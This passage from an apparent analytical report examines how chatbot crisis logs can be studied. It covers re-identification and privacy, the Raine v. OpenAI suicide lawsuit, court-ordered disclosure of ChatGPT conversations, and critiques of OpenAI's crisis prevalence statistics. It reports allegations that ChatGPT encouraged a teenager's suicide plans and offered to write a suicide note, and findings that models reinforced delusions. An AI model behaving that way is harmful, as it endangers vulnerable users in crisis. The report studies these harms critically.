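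Direct quotations can also identify the person quoted, as they can with shared ChatGPT links. Ko and colleagues describe an agent that matched an interviewee to a public profile containing almost the same phrases. The review *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them* warns that people who know the speaker may recognise their way of speaking even if the researcher sees nothing identifying in it. A paper on crisis logs should therefore quote only when the exact wording matters, and preferably after the donor has approved the quotation.

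The logs also describe people who never agreed to take part. Mara's message shows that Jen intervened in a suicidal crisis and that Dr Okafor changed her treatment. Other users accuse a partner of abuse or repeat what a therapist said in private, and the person they describe cannot correct the account. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 11% of Nigerian women's health conversations and 9% of Pakistani women's concerned a dependant. Zaman and Hoque's instructions were to treat symptoms as the user's own by default, so their figures may attribute some of these people's illnesses to the donor.

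*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) discusses a similar problem with email. Alice and Bob agree to let a company analyse their messages, and Alice writes to Bob about Carol, who has not consented. The paper supports a rule that processing based on a user's consent must not harm the rights of people like Carol.

Asking every relative and therapist for permission would be impractical, and it would reveal the donor's crisis to them. Researchers can instead remove details about other people more strictly than details about the donor, and never quote passages about those people. They can also decline uploaded images and files, which *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) identifies as another source of information about friends, relatives and colleagues.

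### Controlling who can read the text

Those who favour using such logs reply that text can be reasonably safe without being anonymous. Ford and colleagues conclude that the risk of re-identification from clinical text is "very low" when the text is de-identified and kept in a secure environment. They also point out that much of what clinicians know about mental illness exists only in written notes, so a ban would hold back research on patients with mental illness more than research on others.

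Access controls work because re-identification requires someone both able and willing to do it. If researchers publish 1,000 logs and 4% are identifiable, anyone with an AI agent can try them all and might expose 40 people. In a secure environment those 40 logs are just as revealing, but only a few vetted researchers can read them, and they have no search engine. A contract can forbid them to identify or profile anyone, and if they break it they could lose their access and perhaps their jobs.

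This is a good argument for analysing crisis logs under strict control, though Ford and colleagues' conclusion rests on clinical records, mostly in Britain. A chatbot history can be far longer than clinical notes and is in the user's own words. Controls also cannot stop a researcher from recognising a neighbour, or protect the text if someone breaks into the system. So it still makes sense to remove names first. Staff at a Canadian crisis line did this by hand before sending transcripts to researchers, according to *Developing Recommendations to Improve Crisis Line Supports for Public Safety Personnel*.

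The argument does not support releasing full crisis histories to the public, since nobody can enforce a contract against unknown readers. Teams that want to publish less sensitive chats should first have several AI agents try to identify donors from the cleaned text, as Li and colleagues recommend, and withhold anything the agents can trace. They should also tell donors about the remaining risk. Researchers cannot guarantee anonymity for a long chat history, so consent forms should not promise it and should state who will be able to read the text and what they may do with it.

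## Logs that became evidence in lawsuits against OpenAI

A court can give donated chats to readers whom the consent form didn't name. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a teenager's family made parts of his conversations public to support its claim that ChatGPT caused his suicide. In a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations, almost all from users with no connection to the dispute. Health researchers can read the public parts of the teenager's conversations but none of the 20 million.

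### Adam Raine's chats

According to the court filings, Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024. After he died in April 2025, his father searched his iPhone for an explanation. He expected to find it in text messages or social media but found months of conversations with ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that August. The family could read the log without asking OpenAI for it. If Adam had deleted the chats, or if his parents had been unable to unlock the phone, they might never have known about the conversations.

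Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They sued for themselves and for the estate of their son Adam, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the family's side. They allege that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and helped with Adam's suicide plans. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that the chatbot "positioned itself as the only confidant who understood Adam".

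The complaint also includes counts of how often each side mentioned suicide. Fortune (2025) reports 213 mentions by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. This ratio is hard to interpret because ChatGPT's replies are usually much longer than a user's messages. If ChatGPT wrote six times as many words as Adam, both mentioned suicide at about the same rate per word. The count also doesn't distinguish encouragement from a referral to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, whose name contains the word. A codebook like the one Moore and colleagues used, which separates discouraging self-harm from facilitating it, would be more informative.

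According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the family also alleges that OpenAI's own software tracked the conversations in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. It rated 181 of these above 50% confidence, including 23 above 90%. The other 196 scored 50% or less, so the total depends heavily on the threshold. The counts come without an estimate of the software's precision or recall.

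The flags matter more to the lawsuit than the word counts do because they bear on what OpenAI could have known, though they don't show that any employee saw the messages. At the time, OpenAI said it did not refer conversations about self-harm to law enforcement, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025).

### OpenAI's answer

In a court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued that a "full reading" of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it.

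In a blog post the same day, OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted only selected portions of the chats, which needed more context. It said it had given the transcripts to the court under seal to limit how much sensitive material it made public. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI had not explained Adam's last hours. He said the chatbot encouraged Adam during that time and offered to write a suicide note.

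Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, and the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain both kinds of reply to suicidal messages. To judge Adam's log, a reader would need to know what followed each referral, such as whether ChatGPT kept to its advice when he objected or went back to discussing the subject he had raised. A list of the worst replies or a count of the good ones can't show this. The seal protects Adam's privacy but also prevents outsiders from checking how fairly either side chose its evidence.

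Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT. They may also have made him easier to harm, and American courts can hold a defendant responsible for making an existing condition worse. A jury would have to decide which explanation was more likely in his case, and its verdict would not estimate the average effect of chatbots on suicidal teenagers.

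The case was apparently still pending in late 2026, with no public ruling on who may read the full log. Many more suits had followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Many of the private suits in California are now part of a coordinated proceeding (No. 5431), which lets one judge manage related cases.

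### How a lawsuit selects its cases

Usually, no one will pay for years of litigation unless the case involves a death or a grave injury, so someone who lost a month's sleep and quarrelled with a sister is unlikely to sue. The suits that followed *Raine* fit this pattern. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. The following month a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. One of the October suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

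The log must also survive, and someone must find it. The family must then be willing to let strangers read it, to answer questions about their own conduct, and to relive the death each time the case is in the news. Some families will refuse because the log contains things the dead person said about them.

A lawyer then decides whether to take the case. Many American injury lawyers earn a fee only if they win or settle, so they have good reason to prefer cases in which the logs contain plainly harmful replies. Suppose 1,000 people die by suicide after confiding in a chatbot, and the chatbot gave dangerous replies to 100 of them. If one family in ten finds the log and is willing to sue, lawyers see 10 logs with dangerous replies and 90 without. If they accept five of the 10 and one of the 90, five of the six lawsuits will involve dangerous replies, although only one in ten of the people who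 died received them.

Lawyers narrow the selection further when they write the complaint, quoting the passages most likely to persuade a judge. Journalists then choose the most striking of those quotations. A researcher who reads them in a newspaper sees perhaps a few dozen messages from a log of thousands.

Similar complaints are not independent evidence. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight attorneys general shared counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen suits before October. If the same few lawyers look for the same features in new clients' logs, those features will recur across lawsuits regardless of how common they are among users.

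Like the 19 logs in the Stanford study, lawsuits can show that a harm is possible but not how common it is. The Center for Humane Technology, which helped the Raines' lawyers, argues that researchers should not have to rely on litigation for data.

### What discovery can add

A donated log contains only what the user could see. The Raines' lawyers can also request OpenAI's internal records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can make the other hand over evidence. Records of the flags could show whether the software raised them at the time, what score triggered a response, and whether a person ever looked at the account. They would also help to explain the numbers in the complaint. A high score alone would not prove that OpenAI's live system had raised an alarm, because the company also offers outside developers a moderation tool that scores text.

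Lawyers can also use discovery to obtain information that a chat export omits, such as the chatbot's hidden instructions and what its memory held on a given day. Moore, Mock and colleagues lacked this information when they replayed old conversations to GPT-4o. With it, an expert could replay Adam's conversations more faithfully and test whether a chatbot with a different design would have answered differently.

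The Raines allege that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Chat logs could not confirm or refute that claim, but records of the company's design decisions, such as emails, test results and launch schedules, might. Courts can order the release of even very personal records as evidence. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge in the copyright suit ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal.

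The defendant can use the same powers against the family. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. A company can argue that friends and relatives know about other causes of a death. Releasing one log can therefore expose much more of a family's private life to the defendant, and probably no research ethics committee would accept that intrusion for someone who donated logs to a study.

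Researchers never see much of what discovery uncovers. Companies can ask for a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and how they may use it, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence comes out at trial. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits over harm to young users, including one by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had died.

Public bodies may have more reason than grieving families to insist on disclosure. When American states settled with tobacco companies in the 1990s, the companies had to release millions of internal documents, which health researchers still use. The attorneys general now suing OpenAI could ask for similar disclosure of safety tests, thresholds for flags and the results of design experiments, without any user's conversations being released.

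### The order to produce 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had infringed its copyright, and other publishers and authors brought related claims. The news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. The two sides first argued over how many conversations OpenAI should retrieve:

| Date | Step | Conversations |
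|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Publishers propose a sample | More than 1.4 billion |
| June 2025 | OpenAI makes a counter-offer | Up to 20 million |
| July 2025 | Publishers ask the court for a larger sample | 120 million |
| August 2025 | Publishers accept the smaller size and list the conversations | Nearly 20 million |
| November 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to produce the whole sample | 20 million |
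| March 2026 | Judge Wang orders OpenAI to produce more logs | A further 88 million |

The harder argument was over who would search the sample. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations containing the publishers' text. For the rest, it offered categories describing how people had used ChatGPT, without the text. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant to their claims, or about 200 to 1,200 in the sample, but they insisted on receiving all of it. In a letter to the court, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for privacy "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

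In its first objection, filed that November, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that AOL had released supposedly anonymous searches by 650,000 people in 2006, and that two Times reporters had then identified one of them. In its second, filed in December, OpenAI (2025) argued that the users had no part in the case and no chance to object. It also said that its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove private information that did not identify anyone, such as medical details. If the sample included a conversation like that of the invented bookkeeper Mara, the lawyers might not learn her doctor's name but could still read that she had stopped taking her tablets.

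OpenAI had a commercial interest in keeping the logs from its opponents, but its point about medical details was sound, since people may not want strangers to read even an anonymous confession. The company also noted that the court had not made the Times produce its staff's chatbot logs, which the newspaper considered private.

Judge Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but found sufficient safeguards in the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the existing protective order. She also reasoned that conversations unrelated to the news were relevant because OpenAI could use them in its defence to argue that most uses of ChatGPT did not compete with newspapers.

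On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court blocked the wholesale release of wiretapped phone calls. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein found that case different because investigators had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily. He also found no rule that required the least intrusive method.

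The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein asked only whether Judge Wang's rulings were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law". He did not have to decide what balance he would have struck himself. His point about voluntary sharing is also weaker for someone in crisis, who chose to confide in a chatbot but not in a newspaper's lawyers.

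OpenAI has since complied. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says that the Times's outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hire would get access, and that the Times may not publish the data. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* adds that the company has set up controls intended to prevent anyone from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. These restrictions resemble those of a secure research environment, although no ethics committee approved the project.

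For several months in 2025, an earlier order in the same case required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), but the Times still wanted the company to keep certain data from April to September. Someone who wrote about feeling suicidal that spring and deleted the chat the next morning could not have known that OpenAI would keep it because of a copyright dispute.

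In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In October OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports. That is about one in 830,000, which does not directly contradict the publishers' estimate because theirs covered more than verbatim copying. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers were still awaiting a decision in early November.

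### Why health researchers cannot use the sample

Because the expert had a defined sample, OpenAI could report a count out of a known total. The same sample could help researchers study mental health. It contains about 4,200 times as many conversations as the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied, and nobody chose its conversations because a user came to harm. If one conversation in 10,000 mentioned a suicide plan, the sample would contain about 2,000 such conversations.

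But the court ordered disclosure so that the parties could argue about copyright, and the protective order limits access to people working on the case, so a psychiatrist could not simply apply for it. The public can often see documents that a party files to influence a judge's decision, but generally has no right to see raw material exchanged in discovery. Even the October brief is public only in redacted form.

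A lawyer's consultant who noticed a pattern of dangerous replies could not publish it in a medical paper either, because the parties obtained the data for the lawsuit. Users never agreed to the lawyers' access, and that access does not give researchers the users' consent. Using the messages for another new purpose without asking would repeat Crisis Text Line's mistake with Loris.ai, even though research on suicide could benefit users more than a count of copied articles.

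The data would also have serious gaps. OpenAI describes the sample as random consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, so it ends before December 2024, when, according to the complaint, Adam first told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. Researchers also cannot use a sample of separate conversations to track how one user's state changed over weeks. Someone who starts ten chats a day is far more likely to appear in the sample than someone who starts one a month. The logs are not linked to medical records.

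OpenAI offered to use software to sort the irrelevant conversations into categories. Researchers could use the same method to count conversations that mention self-harm without reading them all, with a few vetted clinicians checking a small sample for errors. The copyright parties have no reason to pay for such a study. OpenAI could do it with its own data at any time, but outsiders would then have to trust the company's choice of categories and its error checks.

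### Speaking for a dead user or a minor

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide at 29. According to *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026), she had told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Her family searched her journals and voice memos for an explanation, but found the chats only months after her death, when her best friend thought to look. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the chats in a New York Times essay in August 2025.

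Sophie had prompted ChatGPT to act as a therapist named Harry. In the essay, Reiley reported that Harry had urged her daughter to seek professional help. Axios notes that she also asked whether a chatbot should be required to report such conversations. A lawyer looking for outrageous replies might have passed over this log. Yet sensible advice may not be enough if the chatbot also makes it easier for someone to keep the danger secret.

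Sophie had kept these thoughts from the people who later found them, which is a reason to hesitate before reading her chats. But people often hide suicidal plans because they fear being stopped or want to spare their families, and those reasons may not apply after death. Her parents also had a strong interest in understanding what had happened, and publishing an account might help another family. These are good reasons for the essay, though they don't show what Sophie would have wanted.

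Neither the Common Rule nor the GDPR protects the dead, although European countries may pass their own rules. Most American states have digital property laws that let a service withhold a dead user's private communications unless the user had agreed to disclosure or a court orders it. It is uncertain whether messages to a chatbot count as communications under these laws. The laws also do little to stop a relative who can already unlock the user's phone from reading the messages there.

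Researchers should set a stricter standard than the law does. A family that publishes some passages has not agreed to let a university analyse the whole log, so researchers should ask separately and explain who will read it. They should also look for evidence of the person's own wishes. If Sophie had told the chatbot she hoped her story would help others, that would support using her log, but a request that nobody read the chats should normally rule it out.

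Relatives may disagree about whether to release a log, and it may contain accusations against the person who decides. A parent who withholds an angry passage protects the family's privacy but also changes the evidence. The researchers could accept the omission and record how many messages are missing, as long as they do not describe the log as complete.

Parents have legal authority over a living minor, but US research rules normally require both a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough to understand, the child's own agreement. Adam was 16, old enough to agree or refuse, but nobody could ask him after his death. His parents could bring a claim for his estate, but that authority is a poor guide to what a teenager would have wanted strangers to read.

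Asking a parent for permission to study a living teenager's chats can harm the teenager. A 15-year-old who confides in a chatbot about abuse at home may be safer if the parents never learn that the chats exist. An ethics committee can waive parental permission where it would not protect the child, provided that the researchers add another safeguard, such as an independent adult to advise the teenager. The researchers would also need a plan for reporting abuse.

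Donation studies could avoid some of this guesswork by asking each adult donor what should happen to the log if they die, since the donor's answer would count for more than a relative's guess. A clinician should help word the question because it is uncomfortable, especially in a study of suicidal people.

### Can a court demand donated logs?

In the United States, lawyers can use a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to get records from someone outside a case. A university that holds donated chat logs has no general exemption. If a donor later sued OpenAI, the company might want the log, the donor's survey answers about earlier illness, and any interview in which the donor gave a different account. Prosecutors or a spouse in a custody dispute might also want them.

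A university can ask the judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena, and some judges weigh the harm to research. But a promise of confidentiality does not always prevent disclosure. Researchers at Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who understood that the tapes would stay secret until their deaths. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting on a British request, issued subpoenas for interviews relevant to a murder investigation. An appeals court refused to block the subpoenas in 2012, although a later ruling sharply reduced what the college had to hand over.

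The order in the copyright suit could make such demands harder to resist. Judge Wang treated de-identification and a protective order as important safeguards. A lawyer could therefore argue that donated logs can be disclosed without further protection because researchers have already removed the names to protect donors.

A Certificate of Confidentiality offers much stronger protection. It is a US federal guarantee for research that collects sensitive information about identifiable people. Studies funded by the National Institutes of Health receive one automatically if they qualify, and researchers with other funding can apply. The certificate forbids the research team to disclose such information in a federal, state or local legal proceeding unless the participant consents. The team must therefore refuse a subpoena for it, even if the university would prefer to cooperate.

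The definition of "identifiable" suits chat logs well because it covers information that carries even a very small risk that someone could identify the person by combining it with other sources. A long chat history with the names removed would probably qualify, given how often AI agents have traced people from such text. The protection also covers copies shared with other researchers and continues after the study ends.

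A certificate of confidentiality has exceptions. Researchers may still be legally required to report child abuse or certain infectious diseases, and they may share data for other research that follows the federal rules. A donor can also agree to disclosure, and a company the donor is suing might press them to do so. Few courts have tested these certificates, which do not bind courts in other countries.

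The certificate also doesn't protect the original conversation. If Mara donated her log to a study with a certificate and later sued the chatbot's maker, the researchers could refuse to hand over their copy, but the company would still have its own, and its lawyers could demand the copy on her phone. The certificate would be more useful for protecting records that existed only in the study, such as her answers about her medication and a psychiatrist's notes on her delusions.

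Teams can reduce the remaining risk by collecting less, keeping no list of donors' names and deleting logs on a fixed date. They have to set that date in advance, because destroying records after a subpoena arrives could be illegal.

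## OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI holds ChatGPT's conversations, so it can count signs of crisis without relying on donated logs or court records. It published estimates on 27 October 2025 in a blog post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The estimates cover ordinary users, which avoids much of the selection bias in logs from people who volunteered or sued. But OpenAI chose the definitions, and outsiders cannot check the count.

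### The October 2025 figures

| Type of sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% showed possible signs of a related emergency | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05% contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% showed potentially heightened levels | 0.03% |

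Some people show more than one type of sign, so adding up the rows would count them twice.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The technology newsletter Platformer, in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, converts the shares into 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. Futurism put the number confiding suicidal thoughts at 2.4 million, but 0.15% of 800 million is half that. Even the correct counts are less exact than they look, because 0.07% could be rounded from anything between 0.065% and 0.075%, or 520,000 to 600,000 people, before allowing for mistakes in detection.

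The share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Combining the two figures therefore can't show how many such messages each person sent.

For psychosis and mania, the share of messages flagged is one-seventh of the share of users flagged. If all the flagged messages came from flagged users, each of those users sent, on average, one-seventh as many flagged messages as the average user sends in total. If the average user sent 35 messages a week (an invented figure), that would be five flagged messages per flagged user. This average could reflect many people who each sent a few flagged messages, or a small number like Mara, the invented bookkeeper, who sends 200 messages a night.

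### What OpenAI disclosed about its method

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and a detection system flagged conversations that seemed to fit them. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis, mania and milder signs such as isolated delusions. OpenAI left out depression because its work on suicide already addressed the most acute cases. A severely depressed person who never mentions suicide may therefore not be counted in any row of the table.

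The post omits most of what a researcher would need to repeat the count. It does not give the full taxonomies, the week or weeks studied, the number of conversations examined, or how many flagged messages a user needed to be counted. It also gives no error rates or margins of error for the three shares.

The post reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the chatbot's replies were desirable. This agreement doesn't measure how well the system recognises psychosis in a user. The percentages are also not corrected for chance. They would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if two clinicians each approved half of the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each approved 80%.

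### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's count includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. Suppose that a share p of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania. The classifier finds a fraction r of them (its recall) and wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else (its false positive rate). The flagged share q is then:

q = rp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the true share:

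p = (q − f)/(r − f)

The table applies this formula to a flagged share of 0.07%. All the error rates in it are invented.

| False positive rate (f) | Recall (r) | True share (p) | People among 800 million | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 90% | 0.022% | About 180,000 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.067% | About 530,000 | 86% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.12% | About 960,000 | 86% |

In the first row, the classifier correctly clears 9,995 of every 10,000 people without signs, but 71% of its flags are wrong because people without signs outnumber people with them by thousands to one. In the third row, the true share is higher than the flagged share because the classifier misses half of the cases.

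OpenAI acknowledges the problem of false positives in a footnote, comparing it with testing for a rare disease. But it has not disclosed its error rates or said whether it already corrected the published shares for these errors. If it did, applying the formula again would wrongly correct the shares twice.

OpenAI could estimate the false positive rate by having clinicians read the chats of 10,000 users without signs, but on average only five of those users would be falsely flagged at the higher rate and one at the lower. It would be easier to have clinicians read the chats of a random sample of flagged users and record the fraction flagged correctly (the precision). The true share of users with signs is then q × precision / r, where q is the share flagged and r is the recall. Recall would still be hard to measure, as it was in the study of 19 users.

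The estimate also depends on the rule for counting a user. Suppose one flagged message is enough, and the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 100,000. Someone who sends 50 messages a week has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged that week, while someone who sends 1,000 has about a 1% chance. Heavy users would seem more prone to psychosis even if they were as healthy as everyone else. The flagged share could also rise from one year to the next just because people were sending more messages.

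### How much the definition can change a rate

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the share of conversations counted as being about mental health depends on the definition. The researchers used a language model to score 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. *Defining mental health use of AI* (epocrates, 2026), a summary for clinicians, reports that 0.21% of them were about mental health when the definition required an identifiable real person seeking help with a psychological problem. The share was 4.90%, 23 times as high, when any mental health content counted.

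McBain and colleagues, unlike OpenAI, published their classifier's error rates. In a test on 370 conversations labelled by people, recall was 87%, the false positive rate was 5% and precision was 67%. Putting those rates and the 4.90% into the formula gives a true share slightly below zero, which is impossible. The test was too small to distinguish reliably between a false positive rate of 5% and one of 4%, which would give a true share of 1.1%. For the narrow definition, the false positive rate must be far below 5%, because the classifier flagged only 0.21%.

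Published error rates are therefore useful only if the test is large enough and its data resemble the data being counted. OpenAI's flagged share for psychosis and mania is 0.07%, one-seventieth of 4.90%, so OpenAI would need a much larger test.

McBain and colleagues also warn that published rates don't all measure the same thing. They contrast OpenAI's 0.01% of messages with a survey in which 72% of teenagers said they had used AI chatbots as companions. Rates may count messages, conversations or people, and using a chatbot as a companion is not in itself an emergency. The same caution applies to the rates Anthropic has published for Claude.

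### Signs, diagnoses and harm

Even a perfect classifier could identify users only from what they write. A clinician diagnosing psychosis or mania also asks how long the symptoms have lasted, how the person is coping, and whether drugs or a physical illness could explain them. A flagged user might have a long-standing illness, be intoxicated, or be describing a relative's symptoms. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which examines whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, notes that OpenAI's figure does not distinguish psychosis from delusions associated with AI.

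People who repeat OpenAI's figures tend to drop its qualifiers. Bentley and colleagues (2026), in a paper on testing chatbots for suicide risk, write that about 1.2 million weekly users "indicate a suicide plan or intent", but OpenAI had reported indicators of *potential* planning or intent. The difference matters because someone who writes "I can't do this any more, I know how I'd end it" may or may not have a plan.

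The figures also include people who were already in distress when they opened ChatGPT, so they don't measure the harm ChatGPT adds. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used chatbots during mental health crises, describes chatbots as de facto crisis support for people other services often fail to reach. ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide in any week even if it had no effect.

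A change in the flagged share would not necessarily show whether users were safer. The share could rise because ChatGPT became better at handling crises and more people turned to it, even if fewer of them came to harm. It could also fall if users learned to avoid words that brought up a helpline message, which would not make them any safer.

### Why population surveys are a poor comparison

Platformer compares OpenAI's figures with a survey finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the difference does not show that ChatGPT users are unusually safe.

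The survey covers a year, while OpenAI's figure covers a week. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly share of a fixed group of users would also be 0.15%. If different people showed them each week, it would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. The yearly share must lie between the two, and OpenAI could calculate it by counting each account that showed signs once over a year.

The survey also asked about serious thoughts of suicide, which are more common than explicit signs of planning or intent. It asked everyone in the sample, whereas OpenAI can count only people who raised the subject with ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure covers users of many ages and countries. Researchers could adjust for those differences, but they could not recover thoughts that users never typed.

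Another survey shows how much the time period affects such figures. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* found that 19.2% of young people in the United States said they had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. About a sixth of them, or roughly 3% of all respondents, did so at least weekly. People ask for mental health advice for many reasons other than a crisis, so neither figure can be used to test OpenAI's estimates.

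### The 65% to 80% fall in undesired replies

OpenAI's main claim in the post was that an update to GPT-5 on 3 October had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. This is a measure of how the model behaves. The evidence came from live conversations, clinicians' reviews and automated tests:

| Area | Fall in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in clinicians' reviews, compared with GPT-4o | Share of good replies in automated tests, August to October |
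|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI reported that the share of replies in live traffic that fell short dropped by 65%, but did not publish the share before or after. The drop could be from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. At 7%, one reply in 14 would still fall short, which would be a large number of replies if over a million people a week discuss suicide.

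The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found smaller improvements than those reported for live traffic. The two results don't contradict each other, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult cases. They belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled, but their review is the most direct human check in the post.

The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the replies, and the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If an old and a new model each failed one case in ten at random, then on a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%, though neither is better. The August model scored 27% on the mental health test, so the selection was not that extreme, but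 selection may explain part of the rise to 92%. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

OpenAI also uses its taxonomies to train the model and to grade it. If a taxonomy counts, for example, a long list of breathing exercises as a good response, the model will learn to produce such lists and its score will rise, even if people in crisis find them useless. Graders using different rules would provide a stronger test.

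Such a test now supports the claim that chatbots have improved. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of 77 chatbot versions from several companies. It ran more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users and graded the conversations on 14 behaviours defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so they may have behaved differently in the apps people used.

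The evaluation also found, as Axios reported that month, that a model may urge someone to seek support and, in the same reply, help them write a farewell note. A single pass mark could hide this weakness. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on newer research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources.

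Better replies are a reasonable goal, but they are only a proxy for better outcomes. A user can ignore a helpline number, or feel dismissed and move to a less careful chatbot. OpenAI could have learned more by giving the October update to a random half of users a few weeks early, then comparing how many people in each half still showed signs of crisis a month later and asking volunteers from both how they were. This would still miss people who stopped using ChatGPT, who may have recovered or died.

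### Demands for trends and outside checks

Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, objected that the company had published no historical comparison. In a New York Times article that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he called for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those that social media companies publish on other kinds of safety. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's earlier warning that AI companies are more inclined to release findings that make them look good. The Stanford psychiatrist Eric Lin also asks the large companies for more open data, so that lawmakers can make better-informed decisions, in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

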